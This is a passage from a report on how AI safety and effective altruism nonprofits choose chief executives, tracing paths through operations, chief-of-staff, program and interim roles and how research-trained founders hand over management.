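Guirado's predecessor, Daniel Barcay, was a technology executive who had worked at Google and the satellite company Planet. He became executive director in March 2024, according to The Org's *Daniel Barcay* page. The center had therefore already separated the job from its best-known co-founder, Tristan Harris, who is its president. While Barcay was in charge, the center advertised for a *Principal Liaison for Tristan Harris*, whose duties included keeping Harris aligned with a leadership team that included Barcay and Guirado.

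MIRI has a similar arrangement, with Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair. At both organizations, a chief executive from operations works alongside someone already well known for their ideas. That could make it easier for a board to choose a COO, because the new chief executive doesn't have to replace the founder as a thinker or public figure. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and Guirado's duties now include leading the center's strategy.

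She clearly took the last step, from COO to chief executive, but it is harder to tell whether she had already been running the center day to day, as Bourgon had at MIRI.

### Why small organizations promote people who know their reasoning

AI safety nonprofits may promote from inside more often than other nonprofits do, though no one has measured it. According to 80,000 Hours, many safety organizations have prioritized training and promoting early-career staff because managers with enough "context" are scarce. One expert would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organization's leaders on strategy.

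The expert gave the example of designing a budget for an organization that expects powerful AI soon. An experienced finance director from another sector might want to keep a year's spending in reserve. But if the leaders believe the next three years matter most, they may prefer to spend the money now, and they will want someone who can apply that belief to many smaller choices without asking each time. An operations manager who has heard the arguments behind it can do this, but a newcomer would need months to catch up, and 80,000 Hours reports that busy staff are reluctant to spend time on training.

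Even fairly routine decisions depend on this kind of knowledge. The earlier guide from 80,000 Hours mentions how much legal risk to take over visas and whether to pay for a professional accountant. The better people understand what an organization values, the more decisions it can leave to them. Making those decisions and learning from the results prepares them for a bigger job. Even capable outsiders have few ways to get that practice or show good judgment.

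Promotion from inside moves the vacancy to a more junior level. Junior jobs tend to be better defined, and organizations ask for less knowledge of AI safety when a job is well defined. A new operations manager should therefore be easier to find outside the field than a new chief executive.

How much this matters depends on the organization. 80,000 Hours contrasts MIRI, whose detailed worldview affects all its work, with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group that has less of a house view. An outsider could presumably learn to speak for CSET sooner than for MIRI.

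If the present leaders are wrong about something important, a new chief executive chosen for reasoning as they do may well be wrong about it too. A small nonprofit may also promote someone with excellent judgment who has never managed more than three people, just as it is about to hire thirty. Many of these organizations drew their staff from the effective altruism movement. Some of the people 80,000 Hours interviewed thought sharing the movement's outlook was less important than 80,000 Hours thought it was, though all of them considered it useful.

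### Where the process breaks down

The most common obstacle is probably that the top job is already filled. A growing nonprofit creates new posts for managers and directors, but it still has only one chief executive. Bourgon became COO after about four years and chief executive after another seven, so the "rapid" promotion that 80,000 Hours wrote about did not extend to the last step. Founders still run many safety nonprofits, and a COO under a committed founder in their thirties could wait decades.

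MIRI made Soares president, which opened up his old job while keeping him at the organization. This works only if the incumbent wants a different job and the organization has a real one to offer. Otherwise, an ambitious COO may have to move to another organization, as Scott and Ó hÉigeartaigh did.

A second problem is responsibility without authority. A superior may gladly hand over the budget spreadsheet but keep the decisions about what to spend. A COO in that position can rebuild the whole hiring process and still be unable to stop the executive director from announcing a program that needs ten new people by March. Despite all his work as COO, Bourgon could not set the tone of the institute while Soares was in charge.

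A deputy who can set budgets and hire and dismiss senior staff alone, and who reports directly to the board, already has much of a chief executive's authority. A heavy workload without these responsibilities may not bring such authority.

Promotion can also stall because nobody is ready to take over the old job. The better people are at operations, the more an organization loses by moving them. In a team of two or three, a new chief executive with no replacement has to do both jobs or leave some of the work undone. BERI has few staff to cover such a gap. Cooper's search for a deputy was for only its second core hire in five years. BERI was recruiting for the post again in 2026, when it also expected to make several other hires within a year.

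MIRI could promote Bourgon in 2023 partly because Vermeer was already running the operations team and Rintjema already knew the finances. Bourgon's remark about the office manager who was trying to take all of his job describes this kind of handover.

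## Rising through chief-of-staff, program and interim posts

Malo Bourgon and Elizabeth Cooper became chief executives of organizations where they already worked in operations. Other leaders moved closer to the top job by advising a chief executive, running a program, or serving as interim leader. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), has done all three.

### What a chief of staff learns

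A COO mostly works out how to carry out a plan, while a chief of staff is often present when the leader chooses it and hears the arguments for the rejected options. CEA made this access the selling point when it advertised for a junior associate to work with its chief executive and chief of staff, titling the advertisement *A unique opportunity to be in the room where it happens*.

A chief of staff can also get practice working with the board. In February 2024 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), introduced his new chief of staff, Jasmine Dhaliwal, a former British diplomat. He wrote in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that she had helped him with issues "from board management to external engagement". Most nonprofit COOs aren't responsible for managing the board, so a chief of staff may gain experience that they don't.

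Helping a leader prepare for the board is still easier than answering to it. A chief of staff's authority also comes from the chief executive. If the fundraising team rewrites a budget at the chief of staff's request, they may have found the request sensible or assumed the chief executive was behind it. An outside employer would find it hard to tell which.

Howie Lempel went straight from chief of staff to chief executive of 80,000 Hours in May 2022. He replaced Ben Todd, a co-founder who had become less excited about some of the daily management after ten years. Todd asked the board to consider a change of leadership, and it recommended Lempel. According to 80,000 Hours, Todd expected a smooth handover partly because Lempel was "already doing several parts of the role", and they allowed about a month for it. Todd became president, with no set responsibilities. At METR, Emma Abele also rose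 from chief of staff.

Before becoming a chief of staff, Lempel had worked on economic policy at the Brookings Institution and on white-collar crime for the Manhattan district attorney, and had been Open Philanthropy's first program officer for global catastrophic risks. The board may have given weight to any of this experience.

Some operations staff become chiefs of staff. Jess Binksmith joined 80,000 Hours as an operations specialist and later became its chief of staff, according to its *Meet the team* page. Ryan Fugate was director of operations at GovAI before becoming chief of staff for AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate* page. Berger reported that Paige Henchen left her job as Open Philanthropy's director of operations to become chief of staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. These moves brought all three closer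 to a leader's decisions, but not into the top job.

How well a chief of staff job prepares someone for executive leadership depends partly on which leader they work for. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed five people with the title, four of whom served a single team, such as the one that makes its podcast. 80,000 Hours' 2026 advertisement *Chief of Staff (Operations Team)* sought a "thought partner" for the director of operations, someone who might eventually succeed the director. That job is promising for someone who wants to run operations, but it offers much less exposure to the chief executive's work than being the chief executive's own chief of staff.

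### Program results that outsiders can see

Good operations work is mostly invisible outside the organization, while a program has results that a board can check. If a candidate ran a fellowship, for example, the board can ask how many fellows found jobs in the field and call a few of them.

Rob Gledhill went directly from running a program to being a chief executive. He was head of groups at CEA, which supports local and university effective altruism groups, when he accepted the top job at the British arm of Effective Ventures in autumn 2023. Effective Ventures was a pair of linked charities, one British and one American, that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and several other projects. In *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, Lempel, who had been filling the post, cited Gledhill's record as a consultant, manager and team lead at one of the charity's own projects.

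Gledhill's time at CEA, about two years, was only part of the case for him, since he had also spent eight years in consulting, at Deloitte and McKinsey, and had six years of management experience. But at CEA he had led a team inside the charity he was about to run. The board was in effect moving a program head into a job with less program work and a lot of operations. Effective Ventures left its projects to run their own programs, and its executives handled the legal, financial and oversight work that the projects shared.

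Emily Oehlsen joined the funder Open Philanthropy in April 2021 as a research fellow on the team that chose priorities in global health and wellbeing. By March 2022 she was one of the team's two leaders. About a year later she was running the whole portfolio on an interim basis, and in July 2023, 27 months after joining, she became its managing director. When it announced the promotion, Open Philanthropy praised her management, particularly of the $150 million Regranting Challenge.

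According to Coefficient Giving's *Emily Oehlsen*, she is now president, leads the funder's work on AI and biosecurity, and has managed teams that allocated more than $2 billion. That figure shows how much responsibility she has had, but not how well the grants worked, which can take years to find out. The funder has a separate chief executive, so she has not held the top post. She also has a doctorate in economics and began in a research job. Her career shows how quickly someone can rise through grantmaking, but it is little evidence of the chances of program staff with no research training.

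### Zachary Robinson's route to CEA

Robinson started as a management consultant at Bain and then directed product and strategy at a startup. A college friend suggested a research job at Open Philanthropy. In *Zachary Robinson*, a profile on the effective altruism movement's website, he recalls being surprised, because he did not think of himself as a researcher and knew nothing about global health and development. He got the job and helped identify new causes for the funder, such as air pollution in South Asia.

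He then became chief of staff, managing communications and grantmaking teams and writing policies for the whole organization as it grew, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson*. By his own account, he built and led teams that directed hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. He therefore had a program record too, which makes it hard to attribute his later rise to what he learned by working close to the leader.

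In early 2023 he left to become interim chief executive of the American arm of Effective Ventures. The post was new. Until late 2022 neither of the two charities had a chief executive, and the head of each project reported directly to a board. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX then collapsed, which, according to Effective Ventures, created legal and financial problems for the charities themselves because the projects were not separate legal entities. Board members became involved in daily management and decided that boards should not do an executive's job.

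The charities appointed Lempel in Britain in mid-November 2022 and Robinson in the United States a couple of months later. The jobs were "about handling crises" and helping the charities move to a better long-term structure. Much of the work was operations in the broad sense of coordinating lawyers, money and public statements across many projects. But unlike in his earlier jobs, Robinson was the most senior member of staff and answered to a board.

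Ben West led CEA in 2023 while a committee searched for a permanent chief executive. Robinson's trial during this time was at the charity that housed CEA, under the boards that would make the appointment.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced Robinson's appointment as chief executive in December 2023, and he started in February 2024. For a while he led both CEA and the American charity as chief executive. CEA's *Meet the team* still listed him in that role in late November 2026, along with a new COO, Matt Hurst-Smith, who had joined in June. Robinson also speaks for CEA in public. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he answers the movement's critics and concedes that it has ideas "just strange enough" for people to misread.

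### How CEA searched

The boards gave the search to Max Dalton, CEA's previous head, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours. In April 2023 they published what they wanted, in *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*:

- a compelling strategy for CEA
- dedication to the mission set out in that strategy
- the management experience and leadership ability to carry it out
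- strong judgment, high integrity and clear communication.

A person from operations could offer good evidence for the third item. The first is harder to demonstrate because few operations jobs involve writing a strategy for a whole organization. The committee was open to large changes, even changing CEA's name, so candidates could not simply promise to run the existing plan well.

By the end of August, people had nominated more than 400 candidates for CEO of CEA, according to Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson's *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO*. The search committee had contacted over 150 of them, spoken to about 60 and received more than 25 applications. Around 15 candidates remained, and the committee was looking closely at fewer than five.

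The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* (2023) says the committee considered hundreds of people, "including through dozens of blinded work tests". The claim about hundreds of people is true but makes the search sound more thorough than it was. Most were just names on a list, including more than 30 from one enthusiastic nominator. The serious competition was among the 25 or so who applied.

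The committee also contacted people who had never been chief executives. By its rough estimate, 15% of those it contacted had led an organization at least as large as CEA, another 30% had led a smaller one, and 35% had been senior managers, a group that would include COOs and many chiefs of staff. About half had a high level of "context", for instance from working at an effective altruism organization, and a tenth had very little.

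In a blinded work test, graders don't know who wrote each answer, which helps capable candidates whom nobody on the committee has met and reduces the advantage of a famous name. Around 20 candidates also began drafting a strategic vision for CEA. Because some had far more background than others, the committee paid more attention to how well they reasoned and wrote than to whether it agreed with their plans.

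The committee also relied on reputation. Early in the process, it phoned people who had worked with about 15 of the candidates, whereas most searches leave references to the end. Dalton found these calls very informative, though the committee warned that the information could be noisy. The committee learned less from one of its written tasks than Dalton had hoped, because he had tested it on people with much less experience than the candidates.

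Dalton wrote in a comment on the announcement that Robinson had strong references from Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures. The boards said they unanimously accepted the committee's recommendation partly because they had worked with him at the American charity. Robinson took no part in the decision, according to Effective Ventures. His interim year therefore helped his candidacy, but the boards did not say how much, and he might have been chosen on the work tests and references alone.

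One commenter welcomed the choice but worried about his time at Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CEA's money. The commenter's concern was that a chief executive with friends there might make CEA less independent or be harder for the board to remove. A chief of staff at a funder learns how people there think, and that familiarity is useful to a grantee but also makes some people uneasy.

Another reader asked why CEA hadn't used a professional recruiter, and suggested that effective altruism organizations value familiarity with their own ideas over expertise in the task. An adviser to the committee replied that outside firms had often been unhelpful, or even harmful, with decisions that needed a lot of context, but granted that a search firm might have had useful advice on assessing candidates. The reader had a point, since the committee itself admitted getting stuck several times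 on questions that someone with more executive search experience might have found easier.

### The 80,000 Hours search

Brenton Mayer became interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours in December 2022, after Lempel had gone on leave to run the British arm of Effective Ventures. Mayer was a medical doctor before he joined 80,000 Hours in 2017. He had since become its director of internal systems, a role that fits the definition of operations as well as any other post there. By late 2023, the job involved managing about five people and overseeing operations, legal compliance, hiring and the office.

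In the autumn of 2023 Lempel announced that he would not come back, and in November 80,000 Hours advertised for a permanent chief executive. It thought it would probably hire internally. One of the job's seven duties was to keep the organization "highly organised and functional". The others included working on strategy and with senior staff and donors, inspiring everyone, and dealing with the hardest problems wherever they came up.

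A committee of five considered three internal candidates, dozens of people whom others had suggested and dozens more who applied. It chose Niel Bowerman, and the boards of both Effective Ventures charities approved. Wiblin, in *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours*, lists what the committee scored:

- sound judgment
- the ability to inspire people
- social skills
- making good use of other people's abilities
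- hard work and drive
- resilience and readiness to adapt
- commitment to the organization's mission
- a thorough knowledge of how 80,000 Hours works.

Operations work gives people plenty of chances to show that they understand the organization. Someone who handles contracts, budgets and hiring for every team usually knows how the place works better than anyone who leads just one team. Colleagues can also easily see their drive and resilience, especially when a visa falls through or an office lease ends at a bad moment. Those who manage an operations team can show that they get good work out of people, though a team of five provides little evidence. Long service suggests commitment, but no more so in operations than in writing or careers advising.

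Colleagues see only part of an operations director's judgment. They can see how the director's decisions about legal risk and hiring turn out, but they learn less about how the same person would decide which audience 80,000 Hours should try to reach. Social skills are also only partly visible, since a director may be excellent with staff but hardly ever meet a donor.

The ability to inspire is probably the hardest to show in an operations role, because staff may be very grateful for a working payroll without being inspired by it. An interim chief executive has a much better chance to show it, since the job includes talking to all the staff about where the organization is going.

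Besides what candidates had done in their current posts, the committee considered staff surveys, take-home work tests, candidates' assessments of their biggest successes and mistakes, and the directors' views of the organization's situation. It also consulted Todd and Lempel, the two previous chief executives. A work test lets an operations director demonstrate strategic reasoning to people who may never have seen them do it. The committee said Bowerman had impressed it by using evidence in hard strategic decisions, setting out a clear vision, and being candid about his weaknesses. It expected him to shift the organization's strategy.

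Bowerman had worked in operations as well as research, so his selection doesn't suggest that the committee preferred a researcher to someone from operations. He has a doctorate in climate physics from Oxford and was assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on operations, fundraising and media relations. According to 80,000 Hours' *Niel Bowerman*, that work helped the institute raise an extra £3 million and roughly double in size. He also co-founded CEA and, like Mayer, joined 80,000 Hours in 2017.

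Wiblin's announcement does not name the three internal candidates, so Mayer may have been one of them. Wiblin thanks him for his "dedication and thoughtful management" and reports that he was enthusiastic about the choice and expected to become chief operations officer. In November 2026 Bowerman was still chief executive and Mayer was director of special projects. In 2023, 80,000 Hours described the holder of that post as leading changing projects on the chief executive's behalf, which could include fundraising and the annual review.

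### Interim service as a trial

An interim chief executive makes decisions for months, with staff who can complain to the board and donors who can stop giving. The board therefore learns far more than it could from a work test of a few hours or days, or from hearing a candidate talk about decisions in an interview. It also learns far more than it would from the trial CEA's committee had hoped to use at the end of its search, in which finalists would spend several weeks meeting staff and developing their plans. One reader doubted that experienced executives would agree to such a trial, and the committee said it would use shorter tasks and references for those who wouldn't.

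Some organizations deliberately use an interim post as a trial. When Lempel returned to Open Philanthropy in 2024 to lead its work on global catastrophic risks, Berger made him interim managing director. Berger said they both wanted time to try the arrangement, and that he hoped to make it permanent. Oehlsen later took over that portfolio, according to VoxDev's *Emily Oehlsen*. In 2026 Lempel was advising people and organizations on the arrival of very capable AI and sitting on Forethought's board, according to Forethought's *Howie Lempel*.

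Max Dalton, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2019 during an earlier search for a leader, also went on to get the permanent job. CEA's *Max Dalton appointed as CEA's Executive Director* cites its more consistent record of meeting outside commitments, clearer updates to donors and the board, and high morale under him. Outside the field, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which helps donors plan their giving, kept its two interim co-chief executives after a board review. Its *Leadership Update* (2026) praised the stability they had provided.

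| Person | Temporary post | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Max Dalton | Head of CEA, 2019 | Got the permanent job |
| Malo Bourgon | Chief executive of MIRI on trial, 2023 | Got the permanent job |
| Emily Oehlsen | Head of global health and wellbeing at Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Got the permanent job |
| Zachary Robinson | Chief executive of Effective Ventures US, from early 2023 | Became chief executive of CEA |
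| Ben West | Head of CEA, 2023 | Robinson took over |
| Howie Lempel | Chief executive of Effective Ventures UK, 2022 to 2023 | Gledhill took over |
| Brenton Mayer | Chief executive of 80,000 Hours, from December 2022 | Bowerman took over |
| Howie Lempel | Head of catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, from 2024 | Oehlsen later led the portfolio |

The table can't give a success rate because it mixes people who wanted to stay with people who may not have. Effective Ventures said from the start that Lempel's and Robinson's posts were temporary, so it would be a mistake to count Lempel's departure from the British charity as a failed trial.

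An interim post is also unrepresentative of the permanent job. The board usually wants stability, or in 2022 someone to deal with a crisis, and a person who will be there for a year has good reason to leave a five-year strategy to a successor. An interim leader may therefore do everything the board asked and still give it little evidence of vision, which both committees cared about. After a year the board also knows exactly what it dislikes about the interim leader, while most of an outside candidate's faults are still hidden behind good references.

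Robinson and Mayer were interim leaders at sister organizations, and the same boards approved both appointments within months of each other. Only Robinson became a permanent chief executive, but the two cases differ too much to serve as a natural experiment. Robinson got the top job at CEA without having been its interim head, and the person who had led it that year did not get the job either. Mayer may not have applied for the permanent job at his organization. The two selection committees also had different members, criteria and candidates.

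Even if the cases matched perfectly, one success in two is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. A precise rate would still not show whether the interim post itself had helped, because boards choose interim leaders from people they already trust. If half of all interim leaders who wanted the permanent job got it, compared with one in ten of the other finalists, the whole difference could come from the board's earlier opinion of them. Testing whether the post helps would require comparing interim leaders with equally trusted colleagues who wanted the same job and had never been asked to fill in.

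## How research-trained founders hand over management

Many founders who still run safety nonprofits trained as researchers, and they have less time for research as their organizations grow. Some hire a COO and keep the top job. Others return to research under a new chief executive, share the top job with an experienced manager, or leave the organization's daily work.

The table orders the arrangements by how much authority the founder gives up, from least to most. Few nonprofits publish who approves which decisions, so parts of the table are inferences from job advertisements and announcements. A board can overrule anyone in the table.

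| What the founder does | Who decides the budget | Who decides on hiring | Who decides research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays chief executive and adds a COO | The founder, from the COO's plans | The COO runs the process, and the founder has the last word on senior posts | The founder |
| Becomes head of research | The new chief executive, with the founder consulted | The chief executive, though the founder has a large say over researchers | Mostly the founder |
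| Shares the top job | Mainly the other leader | Each leader for their own side | The founder |
| Withdraws almost entirely | The successor | The successor | The successor, or the groups the nonprofit supports |

### Keeping the top job and adding a COO

Adam Gleave, a machine learning researcher, has run FAR.AI since he founded it with Karl Berzins in July 2022. Berzins had been acting COO of an Australian robotics company and chief of staff at a software company in Berlin, according to FAR.AI's page on him. He became FAR.AI's COO, so Gleave had less management to hand over than most research-trained founders do.

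By August 2025 Berzins was becoming president of FAR.AI, and the organization was looking for his replacement with an advertisement titled *Chief Operating Officer (COO)*. FAR.AI had an annual budget of more than $10 million and expected to double its staff in eighteen months. The new COO would run finance, hiring, legal work, compliance and a shared office with 40 members, and would build systems for a staff of 75 or more.

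FAR.AI wanted the COO to "translate organizational strategy into operational execution", so someone else would set the strategy. The COO would coordinate with Gleave and Berzins on new partnerships and sources of funding. Candidates did not need any experience of AI or research, which suggests that the COO would not choose between research projects.

Boston Nyer now holds the post, Gleave is still chief executive, and Berzins is president. Berzins was therefore the founder who gave up most of his old job. Gleave kept his authority over budget, senior hiring and research, and gained a second experienced manager to carry out his decisions.

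Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks gave his COO a broader job. When the center hired Josué Estrada, it said he would guide "organizational strategy and operations" and lead a new effort to raise money from foundations and from individuals in the technology industry. FAR.AI's COO was only to support fundraising, which is one of the duties that takes research-trained founders furthest from their research. Estrada's experience was unusually relevant because, as COO of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization, he had advised its two founders on strategy.

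The center's announcement is undated, but it mentions work from 2025. It is unclear whether Estrada was still COO in 2026, when Devin Kim became president and Phil Lau became vice president of operations.

The center has publicly assigned "strategy" to a COO and later to a president, while the founder kept the post above both. This may work well if everyone knows what each person means by the word. Otherwise, a department head who wants to start a new program can ask whichever of the three is most likely to agree.

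A more common failure is that the founder keeps making commitments alone and leaves the COO to find the staff and money for them. Hiring a better COO can make this worse, because the founder stops noticing how much those commitments require.

### METR's founder becomes head of research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. It began as a project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by the researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and with DeepMind's chief scientist, led the project. In 2024 she handed the top job to Emma Abele, who had joined as chief of staff the year before.

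| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Abele joins Barnes's team as chief of staff |
| September 2023 | The team announces that it will leave ARC |
| December 2023 | It becomes a separate nonprofit called METR |
| 26 April 2024 | Abele, by now president, becomes executive director, and Barnes becomes head of research |
| February 2025 | Abele goes on leave |
| June 2025 | Barnes appears in an interview as founder and CEO |
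| August 2025 | METR advertises for a director of operations to advise "CEO Beth Barnes" |

The dates for 2023 and 2024 come from METR's *Updates* and its staff pages. Abele's background was in fluid mechanics and teaching about large social problems, according to an earlier version of METR's *Emma Abele*. So she had some scientific training but had not done AI research. As chief of staff she took on more and more responsibility, especially for building and managing the team.

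METR said in the opening of its announcement that it had been adjusting its leadership to fit "the strengths of key team members" and had now "formalized a new structure". The news aggregator PulseAugur reproduces that opening in *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director*. MIRI could have explained its own change a year earlier in similar terms. The word "formalized" suggests that Abele was already doing at least part of the job, as Malo Bourgon had been at MIRI before he got the title.

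Barnes still helped lead METR alongside her research. Abele worked closely with her "to make key decisions and set strategic direction".

METR's job advertisements suggest a similar mixture for budgeting and hiring. They are undated, but two of them come from a time when METR had about 20 people. *Head of Operations* lists the CEO and the head of research as separate posts. The person hired would work with both, and with the COO, to agree on priorities and plan hiring and spending. The technical recruiter, according to *Technical Recruiter*, would report to the COO and write job descriptions with the executive director and whichever manager needed the new person. Under rules like these, a head of research helps plan the budget but no longer has to run the budgeting process.

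The COO also took on some of the external work that a chief executive usually does. METR's page *Rajiv Dattani*, also undated, describes a former McKinsey partner who led relations with AI companies, government evaluators and funders while overseeing operations. So at least two people shared METR's management, and the handover involved more than Barnes and Abele exchanging duties.

Abele's leave began about ten months after she became executive director. The current version of METR's *Emma Abele* lists her as an adviser and board member who has been on leave since February 2025, but gives no reason for the leave. METR's list of updates includes no announcement of Barnes's return to the top job, so its exact date is unclear.

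Barnes was again responsible for some of the work that the 2024 structure had moved away from her. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she said more funding would let METR's executives spend less time raising money, but finding talented people was a bigger problem. "Why can we not hire a senior software engineer?" she asked. AI companies could recruit much more intensively than METR, and she disliked the idea of trying to match them. METR was probably also looking for someone to lead operations.

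By August, METR was advertising for a Director of Operations to advise Barnes on strategy and daily decisions and manage about five operations staff. Fundraising was optional. In the advertisement, METR acknowledged "a significant gap" in its experience of managing teams. It wanted someone who could teach other managers how to deal with poor performance and support struggling staff.

METR's founder is chief executive again, with an operations executive working alongside her. METR has also grown. It lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy team, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

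However, Barnes has not taken back all of the management. METR's *Stephanie Palla* describes Palla as director of operations, in charge of finance, staffing and business operations, with previous experience running operations at a financial technology company. METR's *Chris Painter* describes Painter as president, leading the work with governments and AI companies, and it was Painter who testified to the US Senate in September 2026. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she oversees the technical team. Her job may therefore be similar to a head of research's, with final responsibility for everyone else's work as well.

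### Where a head-of-research arrangement is weak

A founder who becomes head of research formally reports to the new chief executive. But they probably hired many of the staff, they are the reason donors first gave money, and they can judge the research better than anyone else.

Suppose the chief executive cancels a project and its two researchers complain to the founder. If the founder gets the project restored, the researchers learn to take their next complaint to the founder too. If the founder refuses to discuss it, the chief executive keeps their authority, but the founder has to accept a decision they may think is wrong. Most founders can probably do that once or twice, but doing it for years requires either great restraint or real agreement with the chief executive.

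The cost of computing makes it harder to separate research decisions from management decisions. In a history institute, the director can set a budget and let the scholars decide what to study. In AI research, a single experiment may use up money that could have paid for another researcher, so choosing the experiment is also a budget decision. A new chief executive who leaves all research choices to the founder also returns control of a good part of the budget.

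Giving the founder a narrower post may help. MLCommons, an industry consortium that measures the speed and safety of AI systems, made a similar change in June 2024. It announced that Rebecca Weiss had become interim executive director. David Kanter, one of its founders, became head of MLPerf, its main set of speed tests. In *MLCommons Leadership Evolution*, his message to members, Kanter (2024) wrote about new tests for phones, personal computers and cars.

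MLPerf is one set of products, which leaves the rest of the consortium to the executive director, whereas "research" at an organization like METR covers nearly everything it exists to do. A founder who runs a defined program with its own budget should find it easier to stay out of other decisions, although Kanter's case can't show how well this works over time.

### Two presidents at LawZero

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio avoided this problem by not running his nonprofit alone for long. LawZero, in Montreal, develops AI systems that are meant to be safe because they don't act on goals of their own. It launched in June 2025. On June 19 it named Sam Ramadori co-president and executive director, according to *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab* (Hemmadi, 2025). Bengio is the other co-president and the scientific director.

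Ramadori is more a business leader than an operations specialist. He had been chief executive of BrainBox AI, which uses AI to cut energy use in buildings, and a managing partner at two investment firms. LawZero's *Sam Ramadori* describes him as responsible for BrainBox's fundraising and daily management.

LawZero describes the division as Bengio's scientific leadership combined with Ramadori's "operational and strategic expertise". When it appointed Ramadori, it was about to hire more technical staff, seek more donations and set up its governance. Its team page now lists vice presidents for talent, legal affairs, communications, and development and operations, along with two senior directors for research. The vice presidents probably work mostly with Ramadori and the research directors with Bengio, though LawZero doesn't say who reports to whom.

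Ramadori's public role extends beyond management. He has told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, why he thinks AI is becoming less safe as it gets smarter. Bengio answers to other people on research. In January 2026, LawZero appointed a board and a global advisory council to guide it, according to Fortune (2026).

The amount of money involved helps explain this division. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). The two governments will expect contracts, accounts and progress reports on a scale that few scientists would want to supervise.

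It also gives the co-presidents more to disagree about. If Bengio wants to spend $40 million on one large training run and Ramadori wants to keep that money for two more years of salaries, each could reasonably think the decision is theirs. LawZero's announcement includes no rule for settling such a dispute. The board could settle it, but if it had to do so every few months, it would in effect be doing the chief executive's job.

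Bengio probably has more bargaining power than Ramadori, although both are presidents. LawZero introduces Bengio as the most cited AI researcher in the world, and donors are backing his ideas. After a serious disagreement, a board could replace Ramadori more easily than Bengio, because the organization is built around Bengio's methods. An executive in Ramadori's position therefore depends heavily on the founder's goodwill.

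LawZero is weak evidence about handovers, because Bengio had little time to get used to making every decision himself. A founder who has run an organization alone for eight years would have to break that habit as well as hand over duties.

### Andrew Critch's withdrawal from BERI

Critch, the mathematician who founded BERI, also worked full time as a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021. He then became chief executive of a startup, Encultured AI. By about 2023 he was still BERI's president, but as a volunteer working roughly one hour a month.

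An hour a month is enough time to read a report and answer an email, but not to approve expenses, interview candidates or have an opinion on most of what an organization does. Sawyer Bernath had to make those decisions, and Elizabeth Cooper makes them now.

BERI was easier for a researcher to leave than METR or LawZero would be, because it has no large research program of its own and the university groups it supports choose what to study. Critch could therefore hand over management without having to find someone whose scientific judgment he trusted as much as his own.

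When a founder withdraws this completely, the organization may lose something that nobody had written down. A donor may have given mainly because they had known the founder for years. Staff may have relied on the founder to turn down projects that sounded good but didn't fit. A successor from operations can keep everything running smoothly for a year or two before discovering that funding or the sense of direction has weakened. The successor will also need to be replaced eventually, and BERI is trying to arrange this by hiring a deputy to take over.

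### What happens to founders of companies

Researchers have studied founders' departures much more thoroughly in companies than in nonprofits. The best-known work is by Noam Wasserman, whose *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) analyzed 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old. By the fourth year only 40% still had the job, and fewer than a quarter led their company when it went public. Wasserman reported that four in five founders who gave up the post did so under pressure.

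An earlier paper, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), used data on 202 internet companies to study when founders were replaced as chief executive. Replacement was more likely once the company had finished developing its product, and again after each new round of outside investment. The paradox in the title is that both are signs of success. A company with a finished product needs someone who can sell it, and investors who have just put in several million dollars have the power to insist on a new chief executive.

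The first half of that explanation applies fairly well to safety nonprofits. Someone who is excellent at designing experiments with four colleagues may be poor at managing thirty, and METR's advertisement for a director of operations described nearly that gap. The second half applies poorly, because a donor who gives $5 million gets no shares and usually no board seat. The donor can decline to give again, but that threatens the whole organization, not just its founder.

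This may be why so many founders of safety nonprofits are still in charge. At least 11 of the 15 leaders counted earlier had founded or co-founded their organizations, several of which are more than four years old. This count isn't strictly comparable with Wasserman's figure, because he followed companies from the start, while the count covers well-known organizations at one moment. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if nobody can force nonprofit founders out.

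Founders of companies also get something in return for leaving. Wasserman describes a choice between being "rich" and being "king", because a founder who gives up control may end up with a smaller share of a much more valuable company. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he tested this on 6,130 American startups. Each additional level of founder control, meaning control of the board or of the chief executive's post, was associated with a valuation about 17% to 22% lower.

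Founders don't get rich by leaving a nonprofit, so their own preferences matter more than they would in a company. A research-trained founder can gain time for research, and some value this enough to leave voluntarily, but a founder who enjoys running the organization gains very little.

Wasserman's valuations don't prove that replacing founders helps, since investors may force founders out of the most promising companies first. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) partly addresses this problem by using changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which affect how easily a startup can hire a new chief executive away from another employer. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced founders did worse. But when the researchers looked only at replacements that the legal changes made easier or harder, replacement improved performance.

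The reversal matters for the cases here because organizations often change leaders when something is already going badly, so a bad year after a handover is poor evidence that the handover caused it. The result itself may not apply to nonprofits, which have no investors to choose the replacement and no sale price by which to judge success.

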